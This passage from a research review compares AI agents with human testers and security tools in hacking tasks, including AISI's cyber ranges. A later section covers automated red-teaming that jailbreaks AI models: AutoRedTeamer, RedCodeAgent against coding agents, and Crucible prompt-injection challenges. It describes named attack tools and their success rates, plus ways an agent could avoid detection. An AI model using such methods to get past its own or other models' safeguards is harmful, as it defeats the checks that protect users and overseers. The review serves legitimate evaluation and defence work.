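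Luo and colleagues didn't run a scanner or a human tester on the servers either. Metasploit, which scored zero as a competitor in 2024, was one of the agent's tools. Limits of the tools caused 46% of the failures, and the models' misuse of them caused another 42%. Some runs failed, for instance, because Metasploit had no exploit for the flaw. In one successful run, Gemini exploited a flaw that became public after its training data ended, because Metasploit contained an exploit for it. Without a baseline such as a simple script that runs Metasploit with no model, it is hard to tell how much of the 69% comes from the model and how much from exploits people had already written.

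### Tools that read source code

Static analysers search a program's source code for dangerous patterns without running it. They are easier to compare with language models than network scanners are, because an analyser and a model can read the same files, and researchers can count false alarms as well as hits.

Pellew and Raza (2026), in *RealVuln*, ran 15 tools on 26 deliberately vulnerable Python projects. They labelled 676 real flaws by hand, along with 120 traps, which are pieces of code that look dangerous but are safe. Their main score, F3, combines precision P (the share of a tool's reports that are correct) with recall R (the share of the flaws that it finds):

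F3 = 100 × 10PR / (9P + R)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest among the general-purpose models, at 51.7. Semgrep, a widely used analyser that matches code against rules, scored highest among the three rule-based tools, at 17.7. The top score overall was 73.0, for a product from Pellew and Raza's own company, Kolega.Dev.

F3 weights recall nine times as heavily as precision, which favours tools that report a lot. A tool that finds 90% of the flaws scores 75 even if just 30% of its reports are correct, while one that finds 40% of the flaws with 90% of its reports correct scores 42. F1 weights recall and precision equally and reverses the order, giving the tools 45 and 55. Sonnet also overtakes the company's product on F1, by 60.9 to 52.4. The F3 and F1 scores imply that Sonnet found about half of the flaws and 78% of its reports were correct, while the product found about 81% of the flaws and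 39% of its reports were correct.

The rule-based tools came last under every weighting, which is some of the best evidence that models find more than older scanners on the same code. However, the projects are public teaching examples, several of them well known, so the models may have seen the code and its solutions during training. Pellew and Raza plan to add flaws from production software in a later version.

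*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) covers real software, but only four WordPress plugins with known flaws. The model-based approach found three of the four flaws, with a detection rate of up to 63%. Semgrep found none of them and reported 19 other issues. The researchers used Semgrep's free edition with standard rules and note that better rules might have caught more.

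The advantage is less clear on whole projects. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) compares five specialised detectors built on language models, two general agents and four static analysers. Both the model-based tools and the static analysers raised many false alarms. The lowest overall share of false reports was 9% for C and C++ code and 32% for Java. The model-based tools were also expensive to run.

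Small models did worse still. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) tested three open-weight models on a local server and found very low accuracy and many false alarms. The models often mistook a common way of loading a program's settings for an exposed password. They took 10 to 12 hours in total to read 224 files each, whereas a rule-based analyser usually gets through a project of that size in minutes. The older tools are probably also more accurate than models this small.

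Scanners that probe a running website find many flaws, but someone has to sort through their false alarms by hand. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) notes that language models working alone also raise many false alarms, and proposes having the scanner search broadly and the model filter its reports. For an owner who already pays for a scanner, adding a model seems more sensible than replacing the scanner.

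### Fuzzers

Many recent agents run fuzzers rather than replace them. Fuzzing a library requires a harness, a small program that passes the random inputs to the library, and writing one for each library takes skilled work. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole process for 20 libraries at $3.17 each. Its agents found 102 new bugs, and the libraries' maintainers have acknowledged or fixed 90 of them.

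*FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes agents that pick out suspicious code and test it with a fuzzer. They detected 36 of 40 flaws in a benchmark. They also found 41 previously unknown flaws in 19 open-source projects, and maintainers have confirmed 26 of them. Google's OSS-Fuzz service was already fuzzing these projects continuously, which suggests that agents can find flaws that ordinary fuzzing misses. But the system also used extra computing time for fuzzing, and a fair comparison would give a plain fuzzer the same extra time.

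The advantage of agents is easiest to explain for logic bugs, where a program does the wrong thing but may not crash. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) reports that fuzzers for JavaScript engines still have difficulty finding these bugs, because doing so requires understanding what the code is supposed to do. Its system, AFuzz, uses agents to reason about the code directly, starting from earlier bugs. AFuzz found new bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, where an earlier agent, Big Sleep, had already found some.

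### Ten professionals on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* comes closest to a fair comparison with people. Ten professionals and several agents looked for flaws in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers asked the professionals to work for at least ten hours, and counted only the first ten hours of work by ARTEMIS, a multi-agent system. They scored each valid finding for severity and technical difficulty, and gave less credit for flaws that a participant confirmed but did not exploit.

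The paper's summary reports that ARTEMIS placed second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and that certain versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But the version that came second combined several models and cost $59 an hour. The $18 version ran on GPT-5 alone and came seventh, ahead of five professionals.

| | Reports | Valid | Score | Cost per hour | Cost per valid finding |
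|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 | $60 | $46 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | $59 | $66 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | $18 | $30 |
| Average professional | 7.1 | 6.9 | 61.2 | $60 | $87 |

The last column assumes ten hours of work at the hourly rate. The cheap version of ARTEMIS had the lowest cost per valid finding but scored below the average professional. The expensive version scored well above the average professional, at about the same hourly cost. The professionals' $60 hourly rate is based on the average salary of a US penetration tester, but the participants received a flat $2,000, or about $200 an hour for ten hours. At that rate, the average professional's findings cost $290 each. The cost of ARTEMIS excludes the time of the researcher who watched the agents at all times and the university IT staff who monitored the network.

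ARTEMIS raised many more false alarms than the professionals did. Seven of the 22 reports from its two versions were invalid, compared with two of the professionals' 71. In one case it reported logging in with a default password, when the site had rejected the login and sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have seen immediately that the login had failed.

Graphical interfaces also caused ARTEMIS to miss a serious flaw. Eight of the ten professionals found they could take control of a Windows machine through a remote-administration web page. ARTEMIS couldn't operate the page, so it reported some minor faulty settings and moved on. But working from a command line helped it elsewhere. Six professionals found a flaw in one server's management page, but none found the same flaw in an older server, because its outdated encryption kept their browsers from loading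 the page. Both versions of ARTEMIS got in. ARTEMIS could also follow several leads at once by running up to eight sub-agents, whereas one professional noticed a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

The researchers then chose four flaws that ARTEMIS had missed and gave it hints of varying detail. With hints, it found each flaw at least once. As with the 2024 agent, recognising a flaw seems to have been harder for it than exploiting one.

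ARTEMIS's second place is uncertain because each version ran only once, and the researchers acknowledge that the samples were too small for meaningful statistical tests. They designed both ARTEMIS and the scoring system, and the better version would have come third if ranked only by its number of valid findings. The IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. Most professional tests last one or two weeks, so a ten-hour comparison may have favoured faster workers. But the models are now more than a year old, and current ones would probably do better.

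No scanner took part, but the university already used one, Qualys, for monthly checks. The professionals still found 49 different flaws, and each professional found at least one critical flaw. Qualys may have already flagged some flaws that staff had not yet fixed, so these results only roughly indicate what scanners miss.

### XBOW's own figures

XBOW sells an automated penetration tester, and its widely quoted results come from the company. In a 2024 test, outside firms wrote 104 new web hacking challenges for XBOW, which gave five professionals 40 hours to solve as many as possible. XBOW's system solved 85% in 28 minutes. The most experienced professional also solved 85% and did better than the system on the hardest challenges. The next best professional solved 59%, and all five together solved 87.5%.

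The challenges were new, so neither side could look up the answers, and comparing the system with actual professionals gives a stronger baseline than assuming an hourly wage. But the company designed the test and chose the opponents. It also compared the running time of a system that can work on many challenges at once with the full time allowed to each person. Without the computing cost, the 28-minute running time is evidence that the system is fast, but not that it is inexpensive.

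In 2025, XBOW's system reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the outcomes of about 1,060 reports. The companies had fixed 130 and acknowledged another 303. They had marked 208 as duplicates, 209 as informative and 36 as not applicable, and most of the rest were waiting for a decision. So 433 of the 886 reports with a decision, or 49%, were new and accepted. The share rises to 72% if it includes duplicates, which are usually real flaws that someone else reported first. Both figures contradict the article's statement that the companies confirmed every submission.

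Even these rates don't measure the system alone, because XBOW's staff reviewed each finding before submitting it. The ranking also rewards volume, and XBOW could scan thousands of sites at once. HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins told CyberScoop that XBOW's results resembled those of people who make a living from many small bugs rather than a few critical ones.

XBOW uses validators to keep false alarms down, some of which are ordinary programs rather than language models. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes XBOW's Brendan Dolan-Gavitt advising his audience "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability".

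### What a success costs

Published costs per exploit are low, but they don't all measure the same thing. Fang and colleagues paid $3.52 per run, or $8.80 per successful run at a 40% success rate. They estimated $25 for a human expert, assuming half an hour at $50 an hour, but didn't time anyone. In later work on HPTSA, several of the same researchers assumed a human would need an hour and a half, which tripled the estimate to $75.

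The agent's price advantage also depended on having a description of the flaw. Without one, the agent exploited only one flaw in 75 runs. Each run took about as many steps as with the description, so the 75 runs would have cost roughly $260. This is ten times the estimate for a human expert, although that estimate may also assume that the expert already knows what the flaw is.

CVE-Genie cost an average of $2.77 per flaw. If that average covers all 841 flaws, including the failures, each success cost about $5.44. Ullah and colleagues cite an earlier project in which 43 people with security expertise spent 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws in Linux, or almost ten hours per flaw. At $50 an hour, that would be about $490 each. Those flaws were probably harder than most of the ones CVE-Genie attempted, since it reproduced only three of ten flaws of one common memory type. But the gap is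 so wide that agents would probably still be cheaper after a large correction for difficulty. The evidence that agents cost less than people is therefore strongest for reproducing known flaws in open-source software.

False successes raise the real cost of using agents. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026) audits 360 runs of recent penetration-testing systems, which claimed 132 successes, of which only 69 were valid. Dividing the total cost by the claimed successes would make each valid one look about half as expensive as it was, and paying someone to check the claims would add to the cost. The best system, running on GPT-5.1, solved half of the tasks within three attempts.

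Costs also vary between models. In *BSides 2026*, Underhill (2026) describes a test by Tarun Koyalwar in which several models attacked 54 web applications. The most expensive model cost nearly a hundred times as much to run as the cheapest, and neither open-weight nor closed models were consistently cheaper.

### How much skill the operator needs

None of these studies directly tested whether agents reduce the skill an attacker needs. A direct test would compare beginners with an agent to beginners without one on the same targets. The indirect evidence comes mostly from how little instruction the agents received.

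Luo and colleagues gave their agent a short description of its role, two network addresses and the goal of gaining control of the target. The models then chose and operated tools that people normally need training to use. They sometimes did this badly, but the best models still breached about two-thirds of the servers. This supports the claim about skill more than the claim about higher success, because the person typing the instructions needed to know very little. Experts built the scaffold, but they have released it publicly, as the developers of ARTEMIS and CVE-Genie have done with theirs.

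An attacker may not need an expensive model. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) reports that open-weight models running on widely available graphics processors can do at least part of this work. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran four models 100 times each against one deliberately weak system. Google's inexpensive Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in 92% of its attacks on the database, compared with 69% for Claude Sonnet and 44% for a small open-weight Qwen model. In attempts to read stored passwords, Qwen succeeded 60% of the time and Gemini only 2%. An attacker using one cheap model would therefore have got partway into this system fairly reliably, but might have been stuck at the next step.

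In Koyalwar's test, the open-weight models together solved 52 of the 54 targets, and the closed models together solved 48. These pooled totals depend on how many models were in each group. Some successes also came through leaked credentials or leftovers from the test setup. Still, the results suggest that restricting access to the leading closed models would not by itself keep unskilled attackers from getting this level of ability.

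An operator's skill still helps when an agent gets stuck. Koyalwar found that models often identified the right flaw and the right technique, then failed because they sent a malformed request or kept attacking the wrong machine. An experienced operator reading the log could correct such a mistake in a minute, while a beginner might not notice it.

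## Agents against whole simulated networks

Most of the tests described so far set an agent against a single flaw, website or server. An intruder in a company network has to chain dozens of steps across many machines, and an agent that handles single flaws well may lose track of a long attack. Standalone puzzles are also becoming too easy to be useful for comparing the best models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete its expert-level hacking puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

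### How AISI builds and scores a range

In its earlier ranges, AISI planted a chain of weaknesses that leads from surveying the network to controlling it, and estimated how long a human expert would take to follow the chain. The agent starts with network access, which a real attacker would first have to gain.

A step is one link in the planted chain. The Last Ones, the range with the longest record of results, has 32 steps, and a model's score on a run is the share of those steps it completes. A run counts as a completion only if the model reaches the final objective. AISI tells the model whether it has completed the whole task but does not report partial progress to it (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*).

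Counting steps lets AISI compare models that all fail to finish. But the steps differ in difficulty, so a model that completes 16 of 32 hasn't necessarily done half the work. When a model gets stuck at one step, AISI also can't tell whether the model could have completed the later ones.

### How the token budget affects results

AISI limits the number of tokens the model may use in each run. The limit covers both what the model reads and what it writes. Because the model rereads its working record at every turn, a long attack can use tens of millions of tokens.

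In the April 2026 test, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, and Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as it approached the limit. Some failed runs might therefore have succeeded with more tokens.

McFadyen of AISI and colleagues studied this effect on seven benchmarks, two of them in cybersecurity. They found that newer models gain the most from large token budgets, because they can use the extra tokens to solve harder tasks. A test with one small, fixed budget therefore understates what the newest models can do, and the error may grow with each generation. The researchers recommend publishing a curve of success against tokens used, which indicates what attackers could do with a little money or a lot.

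They also compared one long attempt with several shorter ones at the same total cost. Splitting the budget helped least on tasks where the agent's work accumulates, such as programming in a terminal. The comparison left out the cyber tests, but work on a network attack also accumulates, because an agent that starts over loses the access it had gained. Many short runs are therefore probably a poor substitute for one long run.

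### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take it over. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. If the three successful runs covered all 32 steps, the other seven averaged about 18, slightly more than half the steps and close to Opus's average.

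Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as industrial machinery. Mythos Preview failed to complete the simulation in April. It got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so AISI learned little about how well the model could attack industrial systems.

The next month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint of the same model, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. AISI concludes that capability can jump without a new model release. The first completion of Cooling Tower supports that better than the model's rise from three to six completions of The Last Ones, which could be chance with only ten attempts per checkpoint.

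### Zero Energy

Since April, AISI has built a series of harder ranges, and Zero Energy is the hardest so far. Constantin reports that it took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked with SpecterOps, an American security company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on cyber defence, reviewed the security design. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls the network "threat-modelled", meaning that its designers identified the likely attacks in advance and chose protections against them.

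The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate Windows networks for corporate work, management, and research and development. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for privileged tasks, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the machines run endpoint protection software, which watches for malicious activity and tries to block it.

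AISI planted no route through this network, so nobody could be sure that one existed. The agent began on a machine that could reach the network, but the agent had no account there. AISI gave it only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

AISI tested three OpenAI models, and all the completions came from the two newer ones. The table sets them beside the earlier ranges.

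| Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | none |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
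| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has one run fewer because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth. Counting that run as a failure would still give it a 92% success rate. The exact rate is uncertain with so few runs, but the gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be due to chance.

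GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both median runs cost between $10 and $11 an hour, so the newer model was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

AISI reports that the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired tools of their own, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models have reached "Critical", a cyber capability threshold that OpenAI set.

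### The limits of the Zero Energy result

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show how often a member of the public could get the released versions to do the same.

No person or AI system responded to alerts either, so a model that set off an alarm could simply carry on.

The models also started closer to the target than AISI had intended. The design required them to take over the company's outward-facing machines first, but a faulty router setting let them reach protected internal services directly. All the runs took place on this one network, so a success rate of 100% can't show how the models would have done without the fault. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, which suggests that the fault alone was not enough for success. Even so, the result is much better evidence of what an agent can do once inside a network than of its chances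 of breaking in from the internet.

Zorz lists further caveats from AISI's technical report. A set of Windows protections that includes Credential Guard, which isolates stored login secrets, was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The goal was narrow, and an attacker who wanted to steal data or cause damage would have had more to do.

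Other differences could have made the range harder to attack than a real company. Zero Energy had no real users for an attacker to trick, and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in most organisations. It also ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now manage accounts through cloud services, which changes what an attacker has to overcome. AISI adds that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results. The success rate probably overstates how often agents would succeed against a fully protected network with a team watching it, but it may be about right, or even too low, for a neglected one.

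The NCSC calls the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advises IT teams to expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The agency's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* states that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

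The results on the range support the claim about capability, because an older model failed on the same network shortly before two newer ones succeeded every time. A test on one undefended network can't establish the claim about all organisations, which would include a well-monitored bank. But the advice doesn't depend on that broader claim. Agents exploit publicly known flaws more reliably and cheaply than unknown ones, so quick updates and fewer exposed systems should help against much weaker models as well. These measures would help less against an intruder who is already inside and working out new techniques.

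### FrontierCyber: real products without planted flaws

Irregular, a company that tests advanced AI models, also avoids planted flaws, but it uses real products instead of a simulated company. In its FrontierCyber benchmark, a model must achieve a security goal against current off-the-shelf software or hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions look rough. GPT-6 Astra succeeded more often on the Hard challenges (39%) than on the Medium ones (30%), while GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 14% and 17% on Easy, Medium and Hard. The challenges in the highest category, Elite, were harder than the rest, and neither model solved any of them.

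Some of the successes involved zero-days. GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a widely used open-source database that could let an attacker with network access run commands on the server, and another in the JavaScript engine of a common browser. For the browser challenge, Irregular had turned off the sandbox, the layer that confines the damage from a hostile web page. In an ordinary browser, the attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

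Irregular concludes that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The same model got through Zero Energy, which AISI also describes as having hardened services, in every completed run. The targets are different, and hardening is a matter of degree. Zero Energy followed many recommended practices, but it had a router fault and lacked some protections, and nobody responded to the attack. Together, the two results suggest that the layers of protection Zero Energy lacked still make a difference.

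A second Irregular benchmark, CyScenarioBench, is closer to a cyber range because each scenario requires a full multi-stage operation. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios, so most of its failures came on scenarios it solved in other attempts.

### Time horizons

A completed range is a single result on a single network, so it is hard to tell from it how fast models are improving. AISI tracks that improvement using a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert.

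AISI uses a separate set of narrower hacking tasks to estimate the length of task a model would complete 80% of the time. Length here means how long the task takes an expert, not how long the model runs. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It gives each model 2.5 million tokens per task and bases its estimate on the success rates. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was 16 minutes.

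A common way to get from success rates to a horizon is to fit an S-shaped curve. If h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, then the chance of success on a task of length t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The chance is 80% when t equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 1, its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. A headline figure could be either number, so a horizon means little without its reliability threshold.

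AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models over time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Leaving out any single model kept that estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Published results on software tasks from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

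Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. Doubling every 4.7 months from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would have given about 45 minutes by April 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at all six tasks that AISI rated at eight hours or more.

That left AISI with too few hard tasks. A curve can show where success drops only if the models fail some tasks, and the longest task in the set would take an expert 12 hours, so the upper limits on the two models' horizons are very uncertain. Without the cap on tokens, the models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

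The token cap keeps the models comparable but makes them look weaker than they are. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 29 times as many tokens as a time-horizon task allows. Both Astra models are newer than these estimates, so the doubling times describe progress up to early 2026 and may not hold now.

### Defences that respond

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no defences, so AISI planned in April to build ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy added automated endpoint protection, and the two Astra models got through in all 23 of their completed runs. This is good evidence that such software alone does not stop them.

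The agents may have been noticed even where protection software didn't stop them. Such software blocks what it can confidently identify as an attack, but it may only raise an alert about suspicious activity. In a defended company, someone investigates the alert and can then disconnect a machine or disable an account. Nobody did this in Zero Energy, and the university staff in the ARTEMIS study let through actions that they would normally have blocked.

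Irregular has come closer to measuring whether agents can stay hidden, using a set of 22 short challenges that includes a group on evasion. GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 52% on the evasion tasks, about the same as the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. It succeeded every time in the other two groups, where GPT-5.6 Sol had success rates of 94% in simulated network attacks and 85% in finding and exploiting flaws. With so few challenges, the test could have missed a modest improvement in evasion, and evading detection in a short exercise is easier than doing so for a whole day.

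Even a small risk of detection adds up over a long attack. Suppose each step has a chance d of provoking a response that ends the attack, and that the steps are independent. The chance of getting through 32 steps, as many as in The Last Ones, is

(1 − d)^32

This is 52% if d is 2%, 19% if d is 5%, and 3% if d is 10%. In a real attack, some steps are easier to notice than others, and a response doesn't always remove the intruder. But the retries that make an agent effective on an unwatched network would give defenders more chances to notice it.

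However, AISI did not ask the models to stay hidden in these ranges, so we could learn little about how quiet they can be even from a full count of the alerts they caused. An attacker could instruct an agent to avoid risky actions and leave long pauses between steps, though this would slow the attack.

The faster an attack runs, the less time defenders have to react. A median GPT-6.2 Astra run that began at 6 p.m. would end at about 9:30 the next morning, before a security team working office hours had finished reviewing the night's alerts. A team on duty around the clock that noticed the intrusion within an hour would still have more than four hours to stop the fastest run.

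## Agents against the safeguards of AI models

AISI switched off the models' safeguards before testing the models on its ranges. An attacker using a released model has to get past its safeguards, and so does anyone who wants to turn a company's AI assistant against the company. Agents can automate these attacks. The target is an AI model or agent, and an attack succeeds when the target does something its safeguards should prevent, such as giving instructions for a crime or deleting a protected file.

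A fixed prompt set contains the same requests for every model. An optimisation tool rewrites a request repeatedly by one method, such as having a second model rephrase it. A red-team agent picks from several methods, sends the result and uses the reply to choose what to try next. A flat refusal, a vague answer and a misunderstood request are all failures, but each calls for a different second attempt.

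### AutoRedTeamer

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of two agents. One searches recent research papers for jailbreak methods, writes code for the promising ones and tests them. If a method succeeds on fewer than 30% of the test requests, the agent revises it. The other agent runs the attacks. For each harmful request, it looks up which methods worked on similar requests, applies one or more of them, and has a language model judge the target's reply. The system started with four attack methods devised by people and added eight.

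The researchers compared AutoRedTeamer with other tools on 240 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The targets were four models that are now old.

| Method | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRedTeamer | 82% | 69% | 96% | 28% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (optimisation) | 67% | 76% | 96% | 2% |
| TAP (optimisation) | 60% | 66% | 88% | 5% |
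| PAIR (optimisation) | 60% | 53% | 81% | 4% |
| Best of three fixed methods | 63% | 39% | 91% | 14% |

Zhou and colleagues report that AutoRedTeamer had a 20% higher success rate on Llama with 46% less computation. The two numbers seem to come from comparisons with different tools. AutoRedTeamer's 82% success rate is about a fifth higher than AutoDAN-Turbo's 67%, while the 46% matches the drop from PAIR's 26 model calls per request to AutoRedTeamer's 14. AutoDAN-Turbo needed only eight calls per request, but its setup took about 60,000 calls, compared with 82 for AutoRedTeamer's. AutoRedTeamer did worse than AutoDAN-Turbo on GPT-4o and equalled it on Mixtral. Its clearest advantage was on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the hardest target, where it succeeded twice as often as the best alternative.

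With only the four original methods, the agent still reached 75% on Llama. Two of those methods, PAIR and an expert's fixed prompt, scored 60% and 63% when used alone. Choosing and combining methods seems to help, though some of the gain may come from having several different attempts at each request. The eight added methods raised the rate from 75% to 82%, an increase close to what chance could produce with 240 requests.

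### Attacks on coding agents

To succeed against a coding agent, an attacker must get it to write and run working code, whereas a harmful answer is enough against a chatbot. *RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker for coding agents, built on the small model GPT-4o-mini. It has four published jailbreak tools and a fifth tool that suggests different code for the same job. Before each attack, it retrieves the three most similar past successes from its memory. In the main test, a script checked the isolated system after the attack, for example to see whether a file had been deleted. This is more reliable than asking a language model whether the attack worked.

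The main test had 810 cases. These are the results against OpenCodeInterpreter, an open-source coding agent:

| Method | Harmful action carried out | Request refused | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| GCG | 55% | 13% | 32% |
| AdvPrompter | 46% | 15% | 39% |
| AmpleGCG | 41% | 33% | 26% |
| FlipAttack | 38% | 20% | 42% |
| AutoDAN | 29% | 28% | 43% |
| RedCodeAgent | 72% | 8% | 20% |

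None of the five older jailbreak tools did better than making the request directly. Their designers aimed to prevent refusals, but Guo and colleagues explain that a rewritten request may avoid a refusal without producing code that performs the requested task. With AutoDAN, 43% of cases ended with neither a refusal nor a working attack.

The same thing happened in three of the six combinations of target and test set. The older tools helped most where the target refused nearly everything. OpenCodeInterpreter refused 90% of plain requests for malware, and GCG raised the success rate from 9% to 36%. A jailbreak tool's record against chatbots is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a coding agent. Tests of coding agents should always include plain requests.

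RedCodeAgent had the highest success rate in all six combinations, but its lead over plain requests ranged from 5 to 51 percentage points. It raised the success rate from 63% to 73% against Cursor and from 61% to 70% against Codeium, both commercial assistants.

Some of that lead may come from extra attempts, because RedCodeAgent could take up to 35 steps per case. When the researchers gave four of the older tools three rounds each, the best reached 59%. But 91% of RedCodeAgent's successes took four steps or fewer, so long runs explain little of its lead. The comparison with retries did not include the plain request, which might also have improved with repetition. The test system also gave RedCodeAgent an explanation whenever an attack failed, which an outsider attacking someone else's assistant often would not get.

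### The Crucible study

Dreadnode, a company that sells tools for testing AI security, runs Crucible, a website where people try to break AI systems to obtain a hidden flag. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), Dreadnode staff analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges involving language models. They report a success rate of 69.5% for automated attacks and 47.6% for manual ones.

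These rates are per pair of a user and a challenge, and a pair is a success if the user eventually solved the challenge. Only 2% of individual attempts worked. Users tried about four challenges each, which makes roughly 6,600 pairs, and 347 of those pairs involved some automation.

The study is observational, so users chose their own methods. Those who wrote a script were probably more skilled and more committed than the typical user, who made 18 attempts in total. Someone who typed three prompts and left counts as a failure of the manual approach. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge a different selection bias, the tendency to automate hard challenges but not easy ones.

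Automated sessions also averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 in manual ones. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, eight attempts would succeed at least once about 15% of the time, and 472 would almost always succeed. Real attempts are not independent, but the difference in volume alone could explain the gap. The researchers also used volume to define the groups, labelling sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. For less obvious cases, they used a classifier and two language models. Claude 3.7 identified 580 automated sessions, while GPT-4o identified 881.

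"Automated" here covers any program that sends requests, including an ordinary script that tries a list of variations. In 187 of the 347 pairs, the user also attacked by hand. The study has no separate category for AI agents, so it can't show whether agents do better than people.

It is still reasonable evidence that automation is useful. The pairs with automation had a higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so the overall gap doesn't come from people using scripts mainly on the easy ones. But on many challenges, only a handful of users automated anything.

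### AIRTBench

Two months later, the company's *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models as agents on a larger set of Crucible's challenges, 70 in all. Each agent received the same description and starter code as a human contestant and had up to 100 steps to find the flag. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, solving 43 challenges (61%) at least once in ten runs each. It succeeded in 46.9% of single runs.

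Claude succeeded in about three-quarters of its runs on the 43 challenges it could solve and never solved the other 27, so more attempts would probably have added little. If every run had independently had Claude's average chance of success across all 70 challenges, ten runs at each would have solved practically all of them.

The 61% also covers challenges that don't attack language models, such as fooling image classifiers and analysing data. Only 28 of the challenges are about injecting instructions into a language model or extracting its hidden ones. Claude succeeded in 62% of its runs on the main group of prompt injection challenges, but in none of its runs on the three that required extracting a model's hidden instructions.

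Dawson and colleagues also report that agents were over 5,000 times faster than people on hard challenges, but that comparison is nearly meaningless. On one challenge, successful people took an average of 1,296 hours (54 days), and Claude took nine minutes. The human time appears to run from the first submission to the correct one, as it did in the earlier Crucible study, and so to include nights, weekends and weeks spent on other things. Claude's time comes from the one run in ten that succeeded. A fair comparison would count only the time people spent working and would include the agent's failed runs, which on average across the models used almost six times as many tokens as successful ones.

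### Dreadnode's 85% on Llama Scout

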